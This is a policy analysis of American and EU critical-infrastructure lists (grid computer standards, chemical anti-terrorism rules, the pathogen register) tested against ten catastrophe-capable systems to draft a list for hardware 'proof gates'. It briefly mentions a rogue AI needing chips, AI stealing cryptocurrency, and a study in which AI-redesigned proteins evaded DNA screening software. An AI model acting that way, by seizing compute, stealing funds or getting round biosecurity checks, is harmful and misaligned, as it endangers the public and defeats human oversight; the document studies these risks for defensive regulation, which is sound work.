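### Grid computers

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The standards bind American power companies once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One standard, CIP-002, determines which computer systems the grid's cybersecurity rules cover and how strict those rules are. The current version, CIP-002-5.1a, remains in force until its replacement takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards.

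Under NERC's *Definitions of Terms Used in Standards*, a device counts if, when "unavailable, degraded, or misused", it would within 15 minutes harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably.

CIP-002 differs from asset lists based on the harm from loss because its definition also covers assets that could do harm if "misused". A working controller qualifies if an intruder could use it to open the wrong breakers. But the misuse would have to make the grid less reliable, so a device would not qualify merely because a bad command could kill a worker in the turbine hall.

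The 15-minute limit excludes systems whose faults staff would have time to correct. It covers a breaker controller but usually not the controller of a coal conveyor, because the plant has hours of fuel in its bunkers. The same limit would wrongly exclude a DNA synthesiser, whose product might not hurt anyone for weeks. A gate list could instead include systems where people probably wouldn't notice a bad command in time to prevent the harm.

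NARUC's *Core Sector*, a glossary from the association of state utility regulators, gives the rest of the definition, under which redundancy "shall not be considered". Owners therefore can't leave out a device just because the grid has a spare for the equipment it controls. This rule suits a list of systems that need proof-gating, which has to cover spare machines too.

#### How a company rates its systems

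1. The company goes through its control centres, power plants, substations and a few other kinds of site.
2. At each site it finds the programmable devices that meet the definition and groups those that work together into systems.
3. It rates each system high, medium or low against published criteria.
4. It records every high and medium system. For low ones it has to record only the site.
5. A senior manager approves the result, and the company repeats the exercise at least every 15 months. Auditors from the regional body check it.

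The main criteria are these:

| Where the system is | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Control centre that balances supply and demand | 3,000 megawatts (MW) or more of generation | 1,500 to 2,999 MW |
| Control centre that runs several power plants | Runs at least one plant of 1,500 MW or more | 1,500 MW or more in total |
| Power plant | Never | Can affect 1,500 MW or more |
| Substation | Never | Lines of 500 kilovolts (kV) or more, or enough lines of 200 to 499 kV |
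| Equipment that automatically cuts off customers to save the grid | Never | Can cut off 300 MW or more |

Other criteria can raise a rating, such as when a nuclear plant depends on a particular line. Any remaining system that meets the definition is rated low. ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse*, a guide for power companies, stresses that there are many low-impact assets.

Suppose a company runs six 400 MW gas plants from one control centre. The total is 2,400 MW, so the centre's systems are medium. If the company bought a 1,600 MW plant and ran it from the same room, those systems would become high.

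At a single plant with four 500 MW generators, a control network that all four share can affect 2,000 MW, so it is rated medium, while a controller that can stop only one generator is rated low. If the owner splits the shared network into two halves, each can affect only 1,000 MW, and every system at the plant becomes low. Under NERC's guidance, this is acceptable if the owner can show that the halves are separate.

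Splitting the network reduces the damage from one break-in. It helps much less against an attacker who can break into both halves at about the same time, which is easier if both halves run the same software.

For substations between 200 and 499 kV, the criteria use points. Each line of 200 to 299 kV scores 700, and each line of 300 to 499 kV scores 1,300. A substation is rated medium if it is connected to at least three others and its lines total more than 3,000 points. Four 230 kV lines total 2,800 points, which is too few, and a fifth raises the total to 3,500. The points are a crude measure of danger, but an auditor can check them from a map.

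#### Why the criteria have numbers

Companies once used their own methods to decide which of their assets were critical. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 31% of the organisations answering a survey had identified at least one critical asset, and only 29% of those that owned or operated power plants. Some of the others were probably right, because a small company may own nothing critical. But a company that identified none was also exempt from most of the security rules, and Assante asked the industry to look again.

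FERC approved the three ratings in 2013, in an order published in the Federal Register, and they took effect in 2016. An owner who wants a lower rating now has to dispute a megawatt figure.

Choosing the numbers still takes judgement. At present, every control centre that operates transmission lines is rated at least medium, however small. The 2028 version will use a points total based on the lines each centre controls, with a threshold of 6,000. NERC chose that figure after a field test, summarised in FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026). The test covered 22 organisations above and below the threshold, under a range of conditions, and found no effect on the grid serious enough to justify a medium rating for any of them.

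That is decent evidence for relaxing the rules on small control centres, but weak evidence for drawing the line at 6,000, since the centres just above it did no more harm in the test than those just below. Nobody filed a comment or protest, perhaps because the change mostly reduces the burden on owners.

#### Arguments over a single word

The standard applies to "programmable" electronic devices, but nobody defined the word. Alrich, a consultant, recalls in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?* that the drafting team thought everyone knew what it meant. When companies started to prepare in 2014, they found that they disagreed. An official definition would have taken two or three years of drafting and votes, so companies and auditors reached an unwritten understanding instead. An auditor could approve a procedure one month and object to it the next.

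Someone drafting a gate list will probably have the same trouble with terms like "controller" and "remote command". Defining them before the law takes effect would be much easier than arguing about them in audits.

The definitions are also outdated because they assume that each job has its own physical box, but one server can now run many virtual computers, which staff can copy, move or delete in minutes. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that companies will have to track these virtual machines and the hardware they share. NERC asked FERC for the change in July 2024, and the new rules become compulsory in July 2028, though companies may adopt them earlier. Separate standards for cloud services will take longer, and Alrich doubts they will be in place before 2030.

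A gate list would suffer less from this problem, because the gate sits at the breaker, however many virtual computers might send it commands.

#### Exceptions and the systems rated low

Some old equipment can't do what the rules require, and companies currently need approval for an exception. NERC proposed letting companies decide for themselves when a system can't meet a requirement and choose their own alternative protection. FERC accepted the new wording in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) but worried that nobody would see how companies used it. It didn't require advance approval, but it ordered NERC to write criteria, make companies report each use, and send FERC a summary at least once a year with the companies' names removed.

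Owners of old machines would want the same exemption from a proof-gating law. Reporting would show how often they used it, but for machines that could kill people, requiring owners to get approval first seems worth the paperwork.

FERC has also moved to protect systems rated low, because an attacker could use many of them together. In March, FERC (2026) approved a rule that adds checks on remote users and protection for their passwords. The rule starts in July 2029, according to ReliabilityFirst. It doesn't change the ratings but raises the minimum standard for low-rated systems. A gate law could similarly require full gates on the most dangerous machines and a cheaper protection, such as a second approval for remote commands, on the many small ones.

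### Chemicals

From 2007 to 2023, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards applied to sites whose chemicals terrorists might release, steal or sabotage. DHS ran the programme, latterly through CISA. It worked in five steps:

1. DHS published a list of about 300 "chemicals of interest", with a screening quantity for each.
2. A site that held at least that quantity had 60 days to report it in an online questionnaire called a top-screen.
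3. DHS assessed the danger and decided whether the site was high-risk.
4. It put each high-risk site in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous.
5. The site wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards, covering matters such as fences, staff vetting and cybersecurity. Inspectors checked the plan against the site.

The screening quantity depended on what an attacker might do. For chlorine it was 2,500 pounds where the danger was a release on site, but only 500 pounds where the danger was theft. The theft threshold was lower because a thief can take chlorine to a crowded place, while a release on site has to be large to reach the neighbours. Of the regimes described so far, this one was based most directly on harm from misuse, and a site manager could check the quantity against an invoice.

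More than 40,000 sites sent in a top-screen over the life of the programme. Around 3,200 were high-risk near its end, according to *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program* from NAM, a manufacturers' trade group. So roughly one site in twelve stayed on the list. The most useful part of the programme to copy is probably the short questionnaire for every site, followed by a proper assessment of those that might be high-risk.

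In response, more than 3,000 sites removed, reduced or altered their stocks of listed chemicals, according to DHS. A site that switches from chlorine to a safer disinfectant removes the danger, unlike a bank that shrinks for the year-end, whose risk returns in January. But a site that keeps 2,400 pounds and takes more frequent deliveries only moves some of the danger onto the road.

#### What the screening missed

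The programme relied on owners to report their own sites. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. The cause of the fire is disputed. The depot's owner had told the state that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, far above the federal screening quantity, but had never sent DHS a top-screen, so DHS did not know about the site. DHS later began comparing its records with other agencies' to find such sites.

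GAO estimated in 2015 that more than 2,700 sites with toxic chemicals, 44% of the total, had misreported how far a release could travel. GAO found that by 2018 DHS was checking the data and had improved how it scored threat, vulnerability and consequences.

In 2013 GAO estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,100 security plans in its queue. DHS simplified the process and cleared the backlog much sooner. In 2020 GAO reported that inspectors assessed cybersecurity by reviewing policies and interviewing officials at the sites, but that DHS had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years.

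Congress had also exempted some owners, including public waterworks, many of which kept tanks of chlorine. It did so because other agencies regulated these sites, though not always for the same danger.

#### How the programme lapsed

The law behind the programme had an expiry date, which Congress had extended four times, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that supporters tried to bring the bill up in the Senate on 26 July, but an objection blocked them. The Senate then left for its summer break, and the programme ended on 28 July.

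The objection came from Senator Rand Paul, who argued that the programme burdened businesses, kept new ones out of the industry and duplicated other agencies' work. There was some evidence for the last point, as a 2021 GAO audit compared the programme with eight other federal schemes for chemicals and found that six had some overlapping requirements. But the audit also found gaps where sites were exempt, and overlap is a reason to merge inspections rather than to end them all.

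Part of the regulated industry wanted the programme back. The chemical distributors' trade association complained that the lapse left sites "on their own", according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. Companies had already paid for their fences and plans, and in return they got a service they could not buy, because only the government can check a name against its terrorist watchlist. HSToday reported that CISA had checked about 300 new names a day before the lapse, and that around 41,000 people had gone unchecked by late 2023.

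Congress has not revived the programme. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* confirms that the agency can't require reports, inspect sites or make anyone follow a security plan. It can only offer voluntary help through its ChemLock scheme. In January 2026 the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the administration wanted to end ChemLock too, though the blog expected a stopgap budget to preserve some of the funding.

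GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, describes the old programme as discontinued. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in 2025. About 89 million people lived or worked near a site with high-risk chemicals in 2025. In May 2026 CISA was still exploring whether it could use its other powers to restart the watchlist checks.

All the entries lost their legal force together because the law had an expiry date and one senator could stop a quick renewal. Nobody had decided that chlorine was safe or that any of the 3,200 sites should come off the list. A gate law with an expiry clause might leave thousands of gates in place with nobody authorized to check them.

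### Pathogens

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The following year Congress required every laboratory that holds certain dangerous organisms or toxins to register with the government. The Select Agent programme keeps the list of roughly 60 organisms and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles threats to people, and the Department of Agriculture handles threats to animals and plants.

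The law tells officials to consider four things before they list a threat to people:

- what exposure does to human health
- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people
- whether treatments and vaccines exist and work
- anything else that seems relevant, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups.

The criteria have no thresholds, so officials and their scientific advisers have to weigh them together. Since 2012 the worst agents have been in a top tier called Tier 1, which a 2010 executive order reserved for those with the greatest risk of "deliberate misuse" and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating economic damage.

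A laboratory gets permission in these steps:

1. It applies, naming the agents, the rooms, the work and the people involved, and appoints an official who is responsible for compliance.
2. The FBI checks the people.
3. Inspectors visit the laboratory.
4. The programme registers it for up to three years, for the named agents and rooms only.
5. The laboratory has to get approval before it sends an agent elsewhere, and report any theft, loss or release.

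Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must also assess whether each person with access is suitable, and add further physical barriers. The register is precise enough for a gate inspector because it identifies a particular room and the people allowed inside.

#### Keeping the list up to date

Officials have to review the list at least every two years, but a review can take much longer than that to change anything. One review, which began with a request for comments in March 2020, produced its final rules in December 2024. Those rules removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock. In 2017 a National Academies committee had recommended removing one of the three because the restrictions, which make listed organisms harder to steal, were also holding back research on vaccines for cattle and wildlife.

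Officials can update a list faster when they are worried. In November 2021, CDC added certain laboratory-made hybrids of two coronaviruses to its list through a rule that took effect immediately, and accepted public comments afterwards.

#### Organisms without a listed name

A list of names is easy to apply because a laboratory knows what is in its freezer and an inspector can test a sample. But someone could alter an organism or build a new one that isn't on the list. The regulations partly address this by covering modified versions of listed agents and genetic material that can produce a listed virus. An organism that has been changed enough, though, no longer counts as the listed one and may still be dangerous.

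One reply is to regulate by function, so that the rule covers anything able to cause severe disease, whatever its name. A US research policy of May 2024 did this for certain experiments, covering work that people could reasonably expect to make a pathogen more dangerous in specified ways. A functional rule is much harder to evade, but researchers have to predict an experiment's result before they run it, and reviewers can honestly disagree about the prediction. An executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement for the 2024 policy.

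Another reply is to regulate by sequence, the order of the letters in DNA. In 2010 a National Academies committee concluded that officials could not predict from a sequence whether an organism would be dangerous, and would not be able to for the foreseeable future. It suggested a more modest use of sequences, to define more clearly which organisms each listed name covers. AI models have since become far better at predicting what proteins do, so the conclusion about prediction deserves another look, although predicting what a whole organism will do inside a person is much harder.

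Companies that sell synthetic DNA already check orders against sequences from dangerous organisms. In 2024 the White House required this screening for purchases made with federal research money, and planned to extend it in October 2026 to sequences that contribute to disease, even those from unlisted organisms. The May 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace those rules, and they missed the deadline.

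Sequence checks can fail in the same way as names. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that they had used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer so their sequences looked unfamiliar. Screening software missed many of the new versions. After its developers updated it, the software caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. That is a large improvement, but a determined person could try again with the 3% it missed.

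A proof gate on a synthesiser would face the same choice. A computer can prove that an order matches nothing on a list, but not that the order is harmless. So the gate would have to use a sequence list, and someone would have to keep that list ahead of people trying to design around it.

### Inspectors and arguments

Hazard-based lists need inspectors who can visit a site and understand what they see. Suppose a gate law covers 3,200 sites, the number left on the chemical list, and each yearly inspection takes ten working days of staff time, including travel and the report. That is 32,000 working days a year, or 160 inspectors working 200 days each. If the agency shrank to 52 people, as CISA's chemical staff did, and they all did only inspections, they could visit each site about once every three years.

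Enforcement also takes lawyers. In 2019 NERC settled 127 violations of the grid's security standards with one power company for $10 million. Most companies never face a penalty that large, but they all have to keep the records an auditor might ask for.

Disputes continue under these regimes, but they are about questions that are easier to settle. MetLife and its regulators fought over whether the economy could survive the company's collapse, which nobody could test. If a plant owner and an auditor disagree about whether two control networks are separate, an engineer can check by tracing the cables. The hardest arguments are about where to set thresholds and how to define terms, and regulators can have most of those once, in public, before they list anyone.

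The chemical and pathogen lists name materials, not the machines that handle them, so the drafter of a gate list still has to identify which machines to cover. A site with 2,500 pounds of chlorine may have a dozen valves, but perhaps only two could empty the tank. An entry might therefore cover any valve or pump that can release that much chlorine on a computer's command. It would leave out a valve that opens only by hand, since a gate would have no command to check.

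## Checking the lists against machines that could cause a catastrophe

One way to judge the existing lists is to pick systems that could cause a catastrophe and look for them in the legal texts. Ten kinds of system are enough to show where the gaps are.

### Choosing the ten

Tegmark and Omohundro name six of the ten among the things they want to gate: nuclear weapons, biohazard laboratories, DNA synthesisers, AI chips, chip factories and drones. Their bioterrorism scenario suggests a seventh, remotely run laboratories, because the terrorists hire a laboratory to make their virus. In a remotely run laboratory, robots carry out experiments that customers send over the internet, so an attacker might need even less help from people.

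These seven also fit the dangers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Safety report that the scenario comes from. Tegmark and Omohundro cite it for bioterrorism, automated warfare and rogue AI. Laboratories and synthesisers matter for bioterrorism, and launch systems and drones for automated warfare. A rogue AI would need chips to run on.

The other three are grid control centres, large toxic-chemical plants and payment settlement systems. They are examples of critical infrastructure, which Tegmark and Omohundro want to secure but do not itemise. Payment systems are the weakest choice, because an attack on them would mostly cause financial losses rather than deaths. But Tegmark and Omohundro worry about AI systems stealing cryptocurrency on a massive scale, and the systems that settle payments between banks move far more money.

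Someone else might reasonably have chosen dams or airliners. The percentages below describe this set of ten and would change with a different one.

### What the legal texts cover

In the table, "yes" means that a regime covers nearly all large examples of a system, and "partly" means that it leaves out a substantial group. The brackets give the level at which the regime names the system, and whether the reason is harm from loss or from misuse. The NIS2 column assumes that the company is big enough for the directive to apply. The last column covers the American lists of grid computers, chemicals and pathogens.

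| System | US sector | NIS2 | Financial designation | Hazard list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch systems | Partly (sector, loss) | No | No | No |
| High-containment laboratories | Partly (sector, loss) | Partly (company, loss) | No | Yes (site, misuse) |
| DNA synthesisers | No | Partly (company, loss) | No | No |
| Remotely run laboratories | No | Partly (company, loss) | No | No |
| Large AI chip clusters | Partly (sector, loss) | Partly (company, loss) | No | No |
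| Chip factories | Yes (sector, loss) | Yes (company, loss) | No | No |
| Grid control centres | Yes (sector, loss) | Yes (company, loss) | No | Yes (device, misuse) |
| Large toxic-chemical plants | Yes (sector, loss) | Yes (company, loss) | No | Lapsed in 2023 (site, misuse) |
| Payment settlement systems | Yes (sector, loss) | No | Partly (company, loss) | No |
| Drone fleets | Partly (sector, loss) | Partly (company, loss) | No | No |

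Several of these entries depend on definitions that are easy to misread.

#### Nuclear launch systems

The American nuclear sector does not cover launch systems. It excludes the defence-related nuclear facilities of the Departments of Defense and Energy, according to CISA's *Introduction to the Nuclear Sector Risk Management Agency*. FEMA's *Critical Infrastructure Sector Descriptions* includes military installations in the government facilities sector, so a missile silo would belong to the same sector as courthouses and libraries. A submarine would hardly count as a facility. NIS2 excludes public bodies that work in defence.

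Launch systems have military safeguards instead. Many American nuclear weapons have locks that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code, which is fairly close to what a proof gate would do.

#### Laboratories

NIS2 has three entries that might fit a high-containment laboratory. Annex I includes EU reference laboratories and organisations that develop medicines. Annex II includes research organisations, but NIS2 defines these as bodies whose main goal is applied research or development for commercial use, and it excludes educational institutions. By default, NIS2 therefore covers a drug company's laboratory but not a university laboratory that holds the same virus. Governments can choose to add educational institutions, particularly those that do critical research.

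The American pathogen register fits much better because it identifies the room and exists because of misuse. Even so, "yes" is slightly generous, since a laboratory does not have to register if its only dangerous organism is missing from the list.

Remotely run laboratories, often called cloud laboratories, are harder to place. NIS2 defines a cloud service as remote access to shared computing resources, which would not cover robots that handle liquids. A company that runs such a laboratory might still be a research organisation, because the preamble, reproduced in the European Union's *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, counts providing a service as one way to exploit research commercially. But a company that rents out robots may do no research of its own. The table assumes that NIS2 covers these companies.

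Listing the company under NIS2 could make it keep intruders out, but would not solve the main problem, because the directive would not make it check what its own customers are making. NIS2's definition of an incident covers an intruder who alters a customer's order, but not a paying customer who orders something dangerous.

#### Chips

Cloud and data-centre providers are in Annex I of NIS2, but the preamble says the data-centre entry should not apply to "in-house corporate data centres" run for a company's own purposes. If an AI company trains a model on 50,000 chips rented from a cloud provider, the provider is covered, but if the company buys the same chips and puts them in its own building, the data-centre entry no longer applies. The company may still come under NIS2 for another reason, such as selling cloud services, and its duties would then extend to the computers it uses for its own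 work. But a company that only trained models for itself could own one of the largest clusters in Europe and remain outside NIS2.

The American position is similar. CISA's *Information Technology Sector* describes a sector that produces and provides hardware, software and services. A cluster that serves customers fits that description better than one a company uses only internally.

Chip factories are easier to find in the lists. The trade publication Domestic Preparedness places both chips and chip-making equipment in the American information technology sector, and NIS2 has an entry for manufacturers of computer, electronic and optical products. In both cases, the concern is that the factory might stop. The US standards agency NIST has drafted a guide to reducing cybersecurity risks in chip manufacturing. The guide would help keep a factory running safely, but it does not cover what people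 later do with the chips.

#### Chemicals, payments and drones

Chemical plants are in both general lists. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the American chemical sector as handling "potentially dangerous chemicals on which other critical infrastructure sectors rely". That description covers both the danger of the chemicals and the harm to other sectors if they lose their supply, but the legal definition behind all sixteen sectors depends on what happens if the plant is lost. The chemical security programme dealt with misuse, but it has lapsed. The Environmental Protection Agency still requires many of the same sites to plan for accidental releases.

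NIS2 covers banks, trading venues and clearing houses but has no entry for payment systems. Its definition of public administration also excludes central banks, though European central banks oversee the largest payment systems under other rules. In the United States, the Federal Reserve lists eight utilities designated by FSOC, including the Clearing House Interbank Payments System (CHIPS), a private system for large payments, and CLS Bank, which settles foreign-exchange trades. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's own system for large payments, is not on the list, so the table entry is "partly". The Federal Reserve still applies similar standards to it.

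Drones appear in CISA's fact sheets on nuclear plants and commercial facilities only as a threat to those sites, but its description of the transportation sector counts unmanned aircraft as part of aviation. NIS2's aviation entries cover licensed commercial air carriers, airports and air traffic control, which leaves out most drone operators. A fleet that delivers parcels could be covered as a courier service, but no entry would cover a similar fleet that sprays crops. The defence exclusion also leaves out the armed forces' drones.

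The EU's pending changes would not fill these gaps. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Directive amending Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2026) adds no entry for laboratories, synthesisers, in-house chip clusters or drones.

### Recall

Two measures from the study of search engines, recall and precision, help to compare the lists. Recall is the share of dangerous machines that a list includes, and precision is the share of the list's entries that are dangerous. If a country has 40 dangerous machines and its list has 50 entries, 10 of which are dangerous, recall is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, and precision is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.

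Counting the cells in the table gives the recall of each regime:

| Regime | Yes | Partly | Recall, "yes" only | Recall, "yes" and "partly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 4 | 4 | 40% | 80% |
| NIS2 | 3 | 5 | 30% | 80% |
| Financial designation | 0 | 1 | 0% | 10% |
| Hazard lists in force | 2 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

The 80% recall comes from entries as broad as "energy" or "information technology", which are of almost no use to an engineer. A stricter test would count an entry only if it is in force, names a site or a device, and is on the list because of misuse. Of the ten systems, only grid control centres and high-containment laboratories pass. Chemical plants would also have passed before July 2023. If the entry has to name a device, only grid control centres pass.

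The general lists do well on the systems they were designed for. The American sectors fully cover all three infrastructure examples, but only one of the other seven systems, chip factories. NIS2 fully covers two of the infrastructure examples and, among the other seven systems, also only chip factories. DNA synthesisers and remotely run laboratories are the only systems that no American list covers even partly.

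These figures give each kind of system equal weight, although there are far more drones and synthesisers than grid control centres. Counting individual machines would probably lower every list's recall, because the most numerous machines are among those the lists cover worst.

### Precision

Commercial facilities show how low precision can be. CISA's *Commercial Facilities Sector* divides the sector into eight subsectors:

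- entertainment and media
- gaming, such as casinos
- lodging, including campgrounds
- outdoor events, including parades and marathons
- public assembly, including zoos and aquariums
- property, including self-storage
- shops
- sports leagues.

None of the eight subsectors is based on any of the ten systems, so the precision by subsector is zero. CISA's *Introduction to the Commercial Facilities Sector Risk Management Agency* adds bed-and-breakfasts to the lodging group. The list sensibly includes commercial facilities because crowds attract attackers, but a proof gate can't stop someone from walking into a hotel with a gun.

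Precision can be low even in a sector with obvious dangers. According to CISA's undated fact sheet on the nuclear sector, the United States has 96 power reactors, 31 reactors for research and similar purposes, and more than 20,000 licences for medical, industrial and academic uses of nuclear material. If every reactor counts as dangerous and nothing else does, the precision is 127 ÷ 20,127, or about 0.6%. The figure is rough because one licence can cover many items and the count leaves out fuel plants. Some of the licensed material could also do serious harm if stolen, but proof-gating doesn't apply to a sealed capsule of radioactive metal because it doesn't take commands.

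Low precision matters less if a quick second check follows. Only about 8% of the sites that answered the chemical programme's first questionnaire were high-risk, but the others lost little more than the time it took to fill in a form. It would be a mistake to require gates from everyone on a list like that.

### What secrecy makes impossible to calculate

Nobody outside government can calculate either measure for the list of vital assets, because its entries are classified. The same problem applies to the companies on the Section 9 list and to the roughly 100 that CISA has chosen for talks. Judging by the published criteria for vital assets, a large chemical plant may well be on that list, but a DNA synthesiser is almost certainly absent because the deaths it could cause would come too slowly to qualify.

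The NIS2 registers are only slightly more open. Governments have to tell the European Commission how many companies they have listed in each sector, but they do not have to name them, though they had the option to until April 2025.

An official with access to the American list could estimate its precision by drawing 100 entries at random and asking a panel of engineers how many have a machine that could cause mass harm on a digital command. If the panel counted 12, the precision of the whole list would probably be between 6% and 18%, and DHS could publish that range without revealing any site. Estimating recall would be much harder because it requires a separate inventory of dangerous machines, and no such inventory seems to exist.

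### Four filters for a gate list

Systems that could cause a catastrophe do not all need gates, and some that need them can't have useful ones. A drafter could put each candidate through four filters:

1. **Mass harm.** Could one digital command, or the same command sent to many machines, kill or injure a large number of people? Would it at least give an attacker something essential that is hard to get elsewhere?
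2. **A point to gate.** Is there one place that every dangerous command has to pass through?
3. **A formal rule.** Can engineers write the safety rule in terms the machine can measure?
4. **Substitutes.** Could an attacker easily use a similar machine that has no gate?

How much substitutes matter depends on the attack. Someone who wants to black out a particular city has to use the grid that supplies it, so a gate on that grid protects the city even if other countries have none. But someone who wants a strand of DNA can use any synthesiser in the world, including any without a gate.

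#### A grid control centre

A control centre that serves a large area easily passes the mass-harm filter, because it can open many breakers at once and black out a city. A long blackout in winter could kill many people, though a short one may kill few.

**A point to gate.** The gate could be on each breaker or in the control centre, and the best design probably uses both. A gate on each breaker is hard to bypass, but it has no information about the other breakers. Suppose each breaker supplies 60 megawatts (MW) of customers, and the safety rule lets remote commands leave no more than 300 MW without power at any time. Opening a sixth breaker would break the rule, but gates that each check only their own breaker would pass all six commands. The control centre therefore needs a gate that adds up the power all the commands would cut off and signs a permit for each command it accepts. A simpler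 gate on each breaker would check the permit.

**A formal rule.** Checking a command against the 300 MW limit takes simple arithmetic. A complete rule would also have to stop commands that overload the remaining lines, which requires a model of the network. Grid operators already run such models every few minutes, but a proof based on them is only as reliable as the sensor readings. Operators sometimes have to cut off more than 300 MW to save the rest of the grid, so the rule would need an exception, perhaps one that requires a signature from a second control room.

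An attacker can't substitute another grid for the one they are targeting, but they could use its backup control centre, so that needs a gate too. They could also attack substations physically, which no gate would prevent.

The control centre passes all four filters and belongs on the list.

#### A DNA synthesiser

The DNA synthesiser passes the mass-harm test because it could supply an essential ingredient, though making a virus from the DNA takes further laboratory work. The argument for gating this machine would be much weaker if an attacker could easily get the same DNA elsewhere.

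A DNA synthesiser builds DNA one letter at a time by opening valves in the right order, so a gate on the valve controller could check the whole sequence before the machine starts. But an attacker could divide the work among several machines, and each gate would check only its own machine's part. Gates that shared their records could detect this, but sharing would make customers' trade secrets less secure.

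**A formal rule.** This filter is only half passed, because the rule would have to rely on a list of forbidden sequences.

The main substitutes for a gated synthesiser are the ungated ones that laboratories already own. Suppose a country has 2,000 synthesisers that each last ten years, so laboratories replace 200 a year. If the law covered only new machines, 600 would have gates after three years and 1,400 would not. An attacker would choose one of the 1,400. Machines abroad and companies that sell DNA without checking orders are also substitutes.

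A DNA synthesiser still belongs on the list, but the law would also have to cover existing machines and companies that sell DNA. Proof-gating only new machines would add cost and achieve little for years.

#### A shopping centre

Computers in a shopping centre control lifts, lighting, ventilation and some doors. CISA warns that a cyberattack could disable these systems, which would probably close the building. The attacks most likely to kill many people there involve guns, explosives or vehicles, and attackers can carry these out without using the building's computers. Locking the doors during a fire would be deadly, but fire codes generally require exits that people can open by hand from inside.

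**A point to gate.** Each shop may have its own equipment, and the public comes in through many entrances.

It is easy to write a formal rule that the doors must unlock when the fire alarm sounds, but not one that visitors must be harmless.

**Substitutes.** An attacker looking for a crowd could go to a station or a concert instead.

The shopping centre does not meet the mass-harm criterion, and the answers to the other questions give no reason to reconsider. One exception is a centre with an ice rink that uses several tonnes of ammonia as a coolant. A list of devices would cover the rink's ammonia valve just as it would cover a valve in a chemical plant, without listing shopping centres.

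### A draft gate list

Applying the same filters to the other systems gives a first draft. The judgements about formal rules are tentative, because only engineers who know a particular machine can say whether a rule would work.

| System | Where to put the gate | What the gate could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch systems | The circuits that arm and launch the weapon | Judge whether a properly authorised order is wise |
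| High-containment laboratories | Airlocks, exhaust fans and waste sterilisers | Control what people do by hand |
| DNA synthesisers | The valve controller | Recognise a dangerous sequence that is not on the list |
| Remotely run laboratories | The computer that passes orders to the robots | Predict the result of a new experiment |
| Large AI chip clusters | The chips, which would run only approved programs | Prove that a model is safe |
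| Grid control centres | Outgoing commands and the breakers | Stop a physical attack |
| Large toxic-chemical plants | Valves and pumps that could release a large quantity | Stop a leak from a broken pipe |
| Drone fleets | The flight controller in each drone | Stop drones that an attacker has built |

Two of the ten are missing. A chip factory does not meet the mass-harm criterion, because no single command to its machines would hurt many people. But it is a good place to install gates in chips, and a law could require that without requiring gates on the factory's own equipment.

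Payment settlement fails the mass-harm filter because the harm it could cause is mainly financial, although a drafter who counted economic collapse as mass harm would include it. It would easily pass the other filters. CLS already settles one side of a currency trade if and only if it also settles the other. This rule protects banks from a trading partner that defaults partway through a trade, not from theft, but it shows that a payment system can check a formal condition before money moves.

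Nuclear launch systems score best on the filters, but a civilian law is least likely to cover them, so they would need a separate military rule. A law could easily cover commercial drone fleets, but hobbyists can build drones from ordinary parts, so gates would mainly prevent someone from taking over a large existing fleet.

### Why a government might use its existing lists anyway

A government could accept all these gaps and still have good reasons to start with the lists it has.

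It would save years of work on legal authority. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 memorandum directed federal agencies to set minimum security requirements by regulation, a shift away from the voluntary approach that began under President Clinton. The EU may soon have a more precise tool. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act alongside its changes to NIS2. According to the law firm COBALT, the act would let the Commission identify "key ICT assets", specific components that NIS2 companies use for essential or sensitive functions. The Commission could then ban components from high-risk suppliers, with penalties of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. Regulators with a similar power could add a list of devices to an existing list of companies.

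Existing regimes also include records of who the owners are. NIS2 registers contain their contact details, and the US has every nuclear licence holder on file. Without these records, a new agency might spend years finding the same people.

Finally, some regimes already have experienced inspectors. Federal bank supervisors examine information technology at CHIPS, which New York State's financial regulator also supervises. Inspectors who know a system can learn to check a gate much faster than newcomers can learn the system.

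These arguments are strong where they apply, but the table shows that they apply to few of the ten systems. In the United States, legal authority, known owners and working inspectors all exist for only three of the ten: high-containment laboratories, grid control centres and private payment systems. The government still has the names of many chemical plant owners, but it has lost the authority to inspect the plants' security. The lists provide little or nothing to build on for synthesisers, remotely run laboratories and in-house chip clusters.

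Being on a sector list does not mean that an inspector has ever visited a site. CISA's *Commercial Facilities Sector-Specific Plan* (2015) says that most of the sector's sites "operate with minimal regulations" and describes its own programme as voluntary. The work ordered by the 2024 memorandum is on hold.

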